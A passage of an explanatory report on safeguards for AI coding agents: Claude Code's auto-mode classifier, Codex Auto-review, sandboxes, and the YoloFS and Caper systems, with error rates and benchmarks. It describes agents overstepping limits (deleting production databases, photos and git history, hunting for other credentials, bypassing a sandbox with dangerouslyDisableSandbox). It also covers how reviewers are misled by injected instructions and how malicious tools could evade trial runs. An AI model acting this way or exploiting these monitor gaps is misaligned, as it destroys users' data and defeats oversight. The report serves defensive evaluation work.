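| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |

CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands and blocked 3 safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dangerous commands caught with the share of blocks that were correct, is 85.6%. The fixed rules decided all but 23 commands. CARE consulted the language model on those 23, and the model's only contribution was to reduce false alarms from six to three. Lowering the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would have raised the rules' catch rate to 96.8%, but they would have blocked 23.1% of the safe commands.

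CARE did less well on other material. A model wrote 600 commands in pursuit of harmful goals, and 74.8% of them ran successfully in a test environment with no filter, compared with 52.5% with CARE. On three further collections, CARE blocked between 8% and 13% of the safe commands.

The dangerous commands in the main test also came mostly from collections of simulated attacks, whereas an agent's own mistakes tend to look like normal work. CARE doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't tell whether the user wanted a deletion. Wu and colleagues tried it on 682 coding tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm. Harm occurred in 15.0% of the tasks with CARE and 19.7% with no approval. On their 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool, CARE made almost no difference (69.6% against 71.6%).

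### Approval fatigue

A person can consider context that a filter lacks, but only if they read the prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If 97 prompts in 100 concern harmless commands, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97% of the prompts. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the users, the models and the rules about when to prompt may all have changed in between. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

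Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, which allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with `python`, and one person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no checks.

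In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let actions run without review. In another 31, a prompt gave the user too little information. Codex once asked a user to approve a dense line of shell code that only replaced one word in a file. People who can't tell what a command will do have little reason to read the next one closely.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

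Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a model reviews most actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code used to ask before every file write and shell command by default. The company introduced auto mode as a preview for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator chooses another setting. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

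The March account describes what happens to each action the agent proposes:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, and so does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule, such as running a code formatter. The harness ignores very broad rules while auto mode is on, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect them through version control.
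3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.
4. In the first stage, the classifier gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it doesn't object, the action runs.
5. If it objects, the second stage gives the model the same material again and asks it to reason before deciding. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user authorised.
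6. If the second stage also says no, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block.
7. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the run.

The second step has a gap, because version control can't restore work that the user hasn't committed.

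The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls, because a web page or file in those results might contain injected instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The tests also showed that with the tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

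The classifier can block a correct action because it doesn't receive tool results. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and tries to cancel job abc123. The list of jobs includes the owner of abc123, but the classifier doesn't receive the list. Under its rules, it blocks the action because the agent chose the target and the user never named it. This protects other people's jobs, but it also blocks the cancellation when abc123 does belong to the user.

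In another of Anthropic's examples, which closely resembles the PocketOS deletion, an agent gets an authorisation error and starts searching files for other credentials. Auto mode's rules call for blocking this search. The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, so nobody knows whether the classifier would have stopped it.

Anthropic has since started giving the classifier a summary of uncommitted changes before a git command that could discard work, and information about whether the destination is public before an upload. Auto mode should now block sending secrets or code to an outside party, even if the user asks.

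### Anthropic's error rates

A false positive here is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful action that it lets through. The March account gives both rates, for the first stage alone and for the two stages together:

| Test material | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
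| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove.

The 17% miss rate represents nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude mistakes that nobody noticed. The classifier may miss those more often.

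In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic says that rewording the classifier's instructions hasn't fixed this without causing bigger problems elsewhere.

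Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier against attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the old version had caught.

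### The classifier compared with people

To justify the change of default in August, Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

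The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so reviewers like these would have added almost nothing. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers probably scored lower because they were not working in their own code. They had no data to lose, they may not have known which files mattered, and people paid for a task often want to finish it. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. People working in their own projects might well catch two or three times as many dangerous commands, but they would have to catch six and a half times as many to match the classifier.

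A second objection is that Anthropic ran the study and sells the product. This casts more doubt on the 89% than on the 13.6%, because Anthropic has not published the commands, and it developed the classifier to block commands of this general kind. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Because the commands were "clearly dangerous", the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches plausible mistakes like the force-push, which it tends to miss.

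The study is therefore evidence that auto mode catches many more obvious dangers than people who click through prompts, but not that it beats someone who reads each command carefully. Anthropic made the same distinction in March, when it said the switch was "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If the safety systems flag smaller problems in auto mode sessions than in manual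 ones, the share with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if auto mode prevented nothing.

### An independent stress test

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues obtained a much worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 routine operations requests for an agent to delete old git branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart failing services or delete old files from cloud storage. The user's general aim was clear, but the requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they might cover and how much was at stake. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the agent could touch. For example, a request about "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered that user's job but not a colleague's similarly named job.

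While working on the tasks in auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode let 115 of them through, a false negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (19.8%).

Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits that skipped the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited a project file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Excluding these edits, the classifier received 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%).

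The edits may matter less in practice than in this test, which used a file in the project folder to represent cloud storage. Deleting a line from that file counted as deleting the stored object, which isn't how real cloud storage works. But some real projects contain files that control live systems, such as the Terraform state file in the DataTalks.Club loss.

Most of the gap between 70% and 17% probably comes from the difficulty of the tasks. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, with names that differed by a few characters, and often the only way to tell them apart was to look up the owner. The classifier doesn't receive the results of that lookup, so it had to guess, which also explains why it blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions it reviewed. Anthropic's 52 actions came from everyday work, in which an agent that goes too far often does something visibly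 drastic. Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not comparable and that theirs doesn't show Anthropic's to be wrong.

With permission checks turned off, the same model safely completed 29.7% of the tasks on the same requests, compared with 32.8% in auto mode. The improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier stopped some unauthorised restarts in production.

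The more relevant figure is the one measured under conditions closer to the user's own work. For a developer whose agent mostly edits code and runs tests, that is Anthropic's figure. For someone who tells an agent to "clean up the stale jobs" on a cluster shared with forty colleagues, it is the figure from Ji et al., and that person should expect auto mode to miss a lot. Both figures describe the classifier as it was in the spring, before Anthropic gave it more context.

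A second outside comparison is less direct because it tested Anthropic's design without the models that design uses. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode in the real Claude Code program, with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. Of their 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm, about the same as with CARE. The rate was 62.7% when the harm was hidden in a tool. The classifier is instructed to inspect scripts that the agent has written, but the material it receives never includes tools that were already in the project.

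### What the error rates mean in use

The effect of these rates depends on how many of an agent's actions are harmful, which nobody has measured. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were harmful, a classifier with a 17% miss rate would stop about 8 of them and let about 2 through. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions. About five in six of the actions it blocked would therefore be harmless, even though it would judge more than 99% of all actions correctly.

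The result changes a good deal with the assumed rate:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Let through | Stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all actions are harmless in every row. If agents improved, a block would therefore be weaker evidence that an action was harmful. If they attempted a tenth as many harmful actions, fewer would get through, but almost every block would be a mistake. Users might then learn to override the classifier without reading its reasons, much as they now click through prompts.

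False alarms do little harm in auto mode, since the agent usually finds another way without the user stepping in. The harmful actions that get through may do serious damage. A team whose agents take 2,000 actions a day would run 10,000 in a working week, and on the middle assumption the classifier would let through about two harmful ones. If the team instead clicked through prompts and caught 13.6% of harmful actions, between eight and nine would get through each week.

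The first stage alone would miss fewer than one of the 10 harmful actions but block about 850 harmless ones, so Anthropic added the second stage. Liu and colleagues make a similar calculation for CARE, using 10,000 commands of which 100 are dangerous. CARE would miss 24 of the dangerous commands and block about 90 safe ones.

At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on the developer's website about companies that use the feature. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms could produce the same figure. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one false alarm. To know whether the classifier is useful, Gusto would have to check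 how many of the denials were correct.

### How Codex differs

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses they can reach. By default, the agent can write only in its workspace and has no network access. It needs approval only for actions that would exceed these limits, such as making a web request or editing a file outside the workspace. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which sends approval requests to a second agent instead of a person.

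Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 prompts.

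The table compares Auto-review, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents it, with Claude Code's auto mode:

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits, including shell commands |
| Material the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls |
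| Repeated denials | Turns to the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The first row matters most for lost files. If a shell command would delete uncommitted work inside the project, Claude Code sends it to a classifier, while Codex runs it without review because the sandbox permits it. For actions outside the project, Codex's sandbox gives firmer protection because it blocks them by default and doesn't depend on a model to recognise the danger.

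Both approaches in the second row have advantages. Codex's reviewer can find out who owns a job because it receives the list that the agent looked up and can run its own read-only checks, but it is also exposed to any hostile instructions in that list. Trębacz and colleagues say that people and programs trying to mislead the reviewer sometimes got it to approve commands it should have refused, and that the company is working on these cases.

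A user who disagrees with a denial in Codex can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. That miss rate is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. The Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection, in which every attack on Claude models in auto mode failed, also covered Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% of the time with Codex's protections turned off. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser tools. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

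### Dividing the work among approvers

The customers in Vorwerck's article leave some decisions to fixed rules and people rather than to the classifier. They do this even though they are probably happier with auto mode than most users, since Anthropic selected them. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto switches to checking every tool call by hand when he works on production systems.

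This division gives each approver the actions it handles best. A fixed rule works well for actions that are never acceptable and are easy to recognise from their text. The classifier handles the large number of ordinary actions, where an occasional miss does limited damage. A person reviews the few actions that could destroy something important, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production.

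People may review commands better if they see fewer prompts, but the tester study suggests that this won't be enough. Even early in a session, before fatigue could build up much, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. The study didn't measure how many mistakes people would catch when changing their own production database, when they have far more reason to read the prompt.

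## Sandboxes, staged changes and undo

A harmful command that gets past an approver does less damage if it can't reach anything important, or if somebody can reverse it. A sandbox prevents some effects. Staging lets a command run but holds its changes back, so the agent or the user can inspect them before they become final. Restoring a backup or issuing a refund reverses an effect that has already happened.

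The right safeguard depends on the action. A sandbox can keep an agent from reading a password, but it can't prevent a bad edit to a source file without also blocking the edits the agent needs to make. Anyone who has a copy of the file from before the bad edit can undo it.

### What a sandbox enforces

A program can open a file or connect to the network only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox gives the kernel a list of the folders and addresses a command may use, and the kernel refuses everything else. The same limits apply to every program the command starts. A text filter that forbids `rm` misses a Python script that deletes the same file, but the kernel can refuse both deletions.

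Codex builds its sandbox from features already in each operating system. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) lists Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and two kernel features on Linux, Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. On Windows, according to InfoQ (2026), Codex runs commands under separate local accounts and uses firewall rules to control their network access. A container goes further and gives a program its own files, processes and network connections. The program can't see the user's other files unless the user shares them.

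Limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with an open network connection could send out a user's SSH keys, which log in to other machines. An agent that can write anywhere could change the system to escape the sandbox and get network access. According to Anthropic's documentation in October 2025, sandboxed commands in Claude Code could by default write only in the working folder but read almost the whole computer. The network limits are then the main protection for the user's secrets, and attackers have found ways through lists of approved addresses.

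A harness's sandbox may also cover only part of what the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in tools, MCP servers or hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set moments. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around all of these to run the whole program in a container or a similar enclosure. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, a sandbox rule against reading a file stops `cat` in the shell but not the built-in Read tool, which needs a separate permission rule.

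Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses in about March 2026 and found that only Codex and Cursor turned on a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot left it to the user to turn one on, and OpenCode had none. Besides the default, Codex users can choose a read-only profile or one called `:danger-full-access`, which OpenAI's *Permissions* reserves for when the user intends such broad access.

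### Too strict and too loose

In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, one cause was a sandbox that didn't suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running a test suite, building a project or using the GPU for machine learning. Others let the agent do harm. Codex deleted one user's personal photographs over two days, despite written rules that limited deletions to the project.

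Both problems arise because a sandbox restricts access by location, and a single folder can contain both a file the agent should edit and one it should leave alone. Tightening the restrictions makes builds fail, because many programs keep settings and downloaded packages outside the project, while loosening them lets the agent do more damage.

As a rough estimate from the reports, a sandbox that limited writes to the project could have stopped at most about 29% of the cases where the researchers knew the location of the harm. These cases involved system files (15%) or the user's other files (14%). Another 13% involved secrets, and stopping those leaks would have required limits on reading or on the network. The remaining 58% happened inside the project, where the agent needs permission to write.

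When a sandbox blocks a command, many harnesses offer to run it again without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues gave Codex 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command would do hidden damage. Each time, the sandbox blocked the command and Codex asked the user to let it run outside the sandbox. The prompt didn't mention the damage, so a user who saw only the command and agreed would have let it run unprotected. Frequent prompts also lead users to turn the sandbox off permanently. In another report, Claude Code bypassed its sandbox with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` option, and no prompt appeared because the user had already approved all shell commands.

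### YoloFS: holding changes back

YoloFS, an experimental filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, makes damage inside the boundary reversible. It runs on Linux and handles every file operation an agent's commands make. When a command writes to a file, YoloFS changes a copy in a separate store. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only records the deletion. Later commands get the altered version, so the agent can keep working while the real files stay unchanged. At the end of the session, the user receives a list of the changes and can commit, discard or postpone them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

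YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned history, so an agent that went back by mistake can go forward again.

Git offers something similar, but only for the files a programmer has told it to track. Secrets and large data files are often not among them. Git also stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. In one of the 290 reports, Claude Code deleted a project's git folder, including more than 76 commits that existed nowhere else.

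Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access. For each folder, the user can allow access, deny it, make the folder read-only, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writing. When a command needs approval to open a file, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. The user can make the answer permanent, and YoloFS treats silence as a refusal. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because users refine the rules during the work instead of predicting at the start which files a job will need.

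Suppose an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious package, whose build script tries to read the user's SSH key and change their shell settings. An ordinary approval prompt would show only a routine build command. YoloFS pauses the attempt to read the key and asks the user about it, and it holds back the settings change. The agent then receives a summary of both attempts and can return to the snapshot from before the build and try a different package.

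### What the YoloFS tests measured

The hidden-damage test used tiny projects of 10 to 41 lines of code. In each task, a command that was supposed to format code or build a package also deleted or overwrote something else. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 without YoloFS, failed 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it examined the program first and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it succeeded in 8 tasks without any hint to look for damage. In one of these, a code formatter deleted two documentation files. The agent saw the deletions in the summary, went back, read the script and concluded that it wasn't a real formatter.

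In the 3 uncorrected tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it to be a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script replaced two settings files, one of them `.env`, with production defaults. The agent read the new contents and found them safe.
- A tool for checking settings rewrote two files. The agent read both and took the changes for corrections.

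The agent had the facts but not the user's view of what a deployment or an installation should change, so a better summary wouldn't have helped. YoloFS still held all these changes back, so the user could have rejected them, but the test didn't include people reviewing the final list. A missing source folder is easy to notice in a project of 10 lines but would be harder to notice among several hundred changed files, especially for someone who has learned to accept such lists without reading them.

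The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| Harness | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code, but only to the level Codex reached with its sandbox. The count excludes the final review, which only YoloFS needs. That review might take a few seconds after a short session and much longer after a day's work.

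### Caper: a trial run before the decision

YoloFS leaves the judgement to the agent that made the mistake, and after it to the user. Caper, which Wu and colleagues describe in their paper of October 2026, gives the same kind of evidence to a separate approver. The agent works inside a container with no network access, and Caper handles each shell command like this:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
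2. It runs the command there and records the files, processes and network connections involved. It withholds the command's output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into an effects report. This lists lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network, text that the command printed, and any reading of protected files such as `.env`. For small text files it includes the lines that changed.
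4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and decides whether to allow the command.
5. If the model allows it, the container stays as it is and the agent receives the output. The command doesn't run a second time.
6. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way.

A text filter can't judge the build command `make clean && make`, but an approver can judge it from the effects report, which lists what the command deleted. The approver can allow the command if it deleted only the `build` folder and block it if it deleted the source code and git history.

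In one test, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because of the likely data loss. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which worked.

The approver typically took about three seconds per command. Model costs rose from $0.006 to about $0.019 per task, which is small compared with the cost of an hour spent restoring a database.

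### The two benchmarks

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in realistic project folders and judges them on what they do there. In 289 of its 716 tasks, an attacker has planted malicious instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. In another 186, the request is reasonable and there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut. In the remaining 241, a note or a setting in the project shows that the request would be unsafe to carry out directly. Fixed rules check the commands and their effects, and a language model looks for harm that the rules miss.

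All 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested often caused harm. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 54.7% of runs, excluding those where it couldn't do the task or refused unnecessarily. Averaged over the models, the rate was 68.3% with no attacker and 70.1% when an attacker had planted instructions. It was highest, at 82.5%, when the project itself contained a warning. Stronger models have appeared since, so these rates are out of date, but attackers were clearly not the main source of harm.

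Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell. Their second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, contains their 102 tasks with harm hidden in a tool, plus a harmless version of each. The tool may be a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. The benchmark builds on 13 small projects from the YoloFS study.

GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in all the runs below:

| Protection | SABER, harm | SABER, done safely | YoloFS-Ext, harm | YoloFS-Ext, done safely |
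|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS, before human review | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

The researchers also tested the CARE filter and three safety models. Across all six existing systems, harm ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% on SABER and from 35.3% to 94.1% on YoloFS-Ext.

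The trial run helped mainly by reducing false alarms, to 1.0% of the harmless twins. When a model read the files and predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm on YoloFS-Ext was even lower, at 3.9%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. A model can predict that almost any tool might delete something, so such predictions give the approver a reason to be cautious even about harmless tools.

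YoloFS looks worse in this comparison than it would in normal use, because Wu and colleagues judged its pending changes before the user had reviewed them. The agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks where it never went back. The small increase on SABER, from 19.7% to 21.2%, could easily be due to chance.

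### How far the results reach

Caper's 1.0% false alarm rate comes from tasks where a harmless tool does one simple job. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, although only 19.7% ended in harm without protection, so it must often have stopped commands that wouldn't have led to harm under SABER's definition. Some of those blocks may have been sensible, such as refusing to let a script read a password file. But the agent also completed fewer SABER tasks safely with Caper than without it, so a developer should expect more interruptions than the 1.0% rate suggests.

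The advantage also varied with the type of harm. In SABER's data-destruction tasks, which most resemble the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club losses, harm occurred in 14.3% of cases with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the lack of a clear advantage shows that observing a deletion doesn't establish whether the user wanted it.

Scoring also affects the results. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's rules after finding false positives, such as counting a command that lists scheduled jobs as one that installs them. The change deserves some scrutiny because their own system, Caper, competes on the test. Under the original rules, Caper's rate was 9.0%, compared with 16.0% to 23.4% for the other systems, so its lead doesn't depend on the correction. Absolute rates are less dependable. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 79.6% of the runs that Hu and colleagues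 counted, but in 52.7% of the tasks in the later study, which used different scoring and counting methods.

Each system attempted each task once, and no attacker adapted to Caper. A malicious tool could detect the trial run and do nothing harmful during it, or delay the damage until the next day. It could also spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Caper checks only shell commands, so an edit made with a built-in tool gets no trial run.

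### Where local undo ends

Caper can restore a container, and YoloFS can discard changes to files, but neither can undo a request that has already reached another company's computer, such as a payment or an email. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single request to Railway. If its job had required access to Railway's API, a network sandbox would have let the request through, and restoring the developer's machine afterwards would have changed nothing at Railway.

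Caper avoids the problem by cutting off the network during the trial run. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could send outgoing requests to a program that records them and returns placeholder answers. The approver would then learn that the agent is trying to pay a supplier $480, but not whether the supplier has already received the money, because the placeholder contains no real information. Somebody would also have to send the real request after approval, so the action that takes effect would not be the one the approver observed.

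SABER is similarly limited because it simulates network services, and Hu and colleagues note that its containers don't reproduce cloud permissions, shared systems or services that run for months. Its results are therefore weak evidence about deletions at a hosting company.

Restoring a machine can even create new problems in remote systems. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, notes the payment in a local file, and then breaks something unrelated. Somebody restores the snapshot from before the payment. This erases the note but doesn't reverse the payment, so the agent pays the invoice again. An idempotency key would prevent the second charge only if the harness could rebuild the same key after the restoration. Similarly, if somebody restores an old Terraform state file after the agent has created new servers, those servers keep running but the file doesn't list them. Records of remote actions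 should therefore be kept outside whatever a rollback restores.

### What services can offer instead

The user's machine can't undo a remote action, so the service has to help. The table shows how five forms of help apply to a deletion, a DNS change and a payment.

| | Deleted file or database | Wrong DNS change | Wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Lists what would disappear | Lists the records that would change, but not whether a new address is right | Shows the price and the seller, but not whether the user wants the goods |
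| Deletion protection | Refuses the deletion until somebody turns the protection off | Saves a record from deletion, but not from a wrong edit | Has no equivalent |
| Delay | Keeps the data recoverable for a time | Gives time to cancel before publication, but also slows urgent repairs | Gives time to cancel before the money moves |
| Backup under a separate credential | Restores everything up to the last copy | Restores the old values | Preserves the receipt but not the money |
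| Compensating action | Rebuilds the data from other records | Writes the old value back | Refunds the money, if the seller agrees |

A preview is most useful when it lists consequences that the command's text leaves out. A person who can't read shell code can still understand "this will delete 3 databases". The service should reject the command if the system has changed since the preview, to avoid repeating the failure of Amazon's slow Enactor.

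Deletion protection, one of Grigorev's remedies after the DataTalks.Club loss, is weaker if the agent's credential can also turn the protection off, because the agent then needs only two requests to delete a database instead of one. The protection still stops an agent that has picked the wrong database by mistake, since the refusal gives it a reason to check, but it may not stop an agent that treats every refusal as an obstacle to get around.

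With delayed deletion, the service hides the data at once but erases it later. Railway's 48-hour delay, which now covers its API, would probably have saved PocketOS's data, because customers noticed the loss the next morning. But if an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data has already been erased. A week would be safer for most companies and would require only some extra storage. The delay has to cover the backups too, and the agent's credential shouldn't allow it to shorten the delay. One disadvantage is that a user who deletes data for privacy reasons may want it gone immediately.

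A backup under a separate credential protects against mistakes that nobody notices until the delay has ended. In a safer setup than those at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the live system can add backups but not delete them, and no machine where an agent works holds the credential that can delete them. The company still loses whatever changed since the last backup, which can be almost a full day of bookings if backups run nightly. For DNS, a copy of the zone file is enough, although caching still delays the repair.

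Payments benefit least from these measures because restoring a copy of the data doesn't bring money back. A delay is the most promising safeguard. Many card payments have two steps: the bank reserves the money, and the seller collects it later. The seller can cancel in between, but the buyer doesn't control that gap. A company can create its own delay by having the agent queue payments, which a separate program sends at 5 p.m. after somebody has read the list. It could similarly hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. This applies staging to requests instead of files. It doesn't suit tasks that need an immediate reply, such as buying a domain and then setting up its records.

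A compensating action is a second action that offsets the first, but it seldom restores the earlier state completely. A refund may arrive days later, if at all. Restoring the old DNS value doesn't recover orders from customers who gave up in the meantime. Reconstructing bookings took Crane a day's work. The closest equivalent for a sent email is a second email with a correction.

Compensating actions can also go wrong. A retried refund may go out twice, and an agent that restores the wrong DNS record creates a second fault. Compensating actions therefore need the same approval and protection against repeats as the original action.

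An agent can reduce the need for these safeguards by leaving steps that are hard to undo until last. If it has to build a website and buy a domain for it, it can build the site first, test it at a temporary address and show it to the user before buying the domain. If the user doesn't like the site or the name, no refund is needed.
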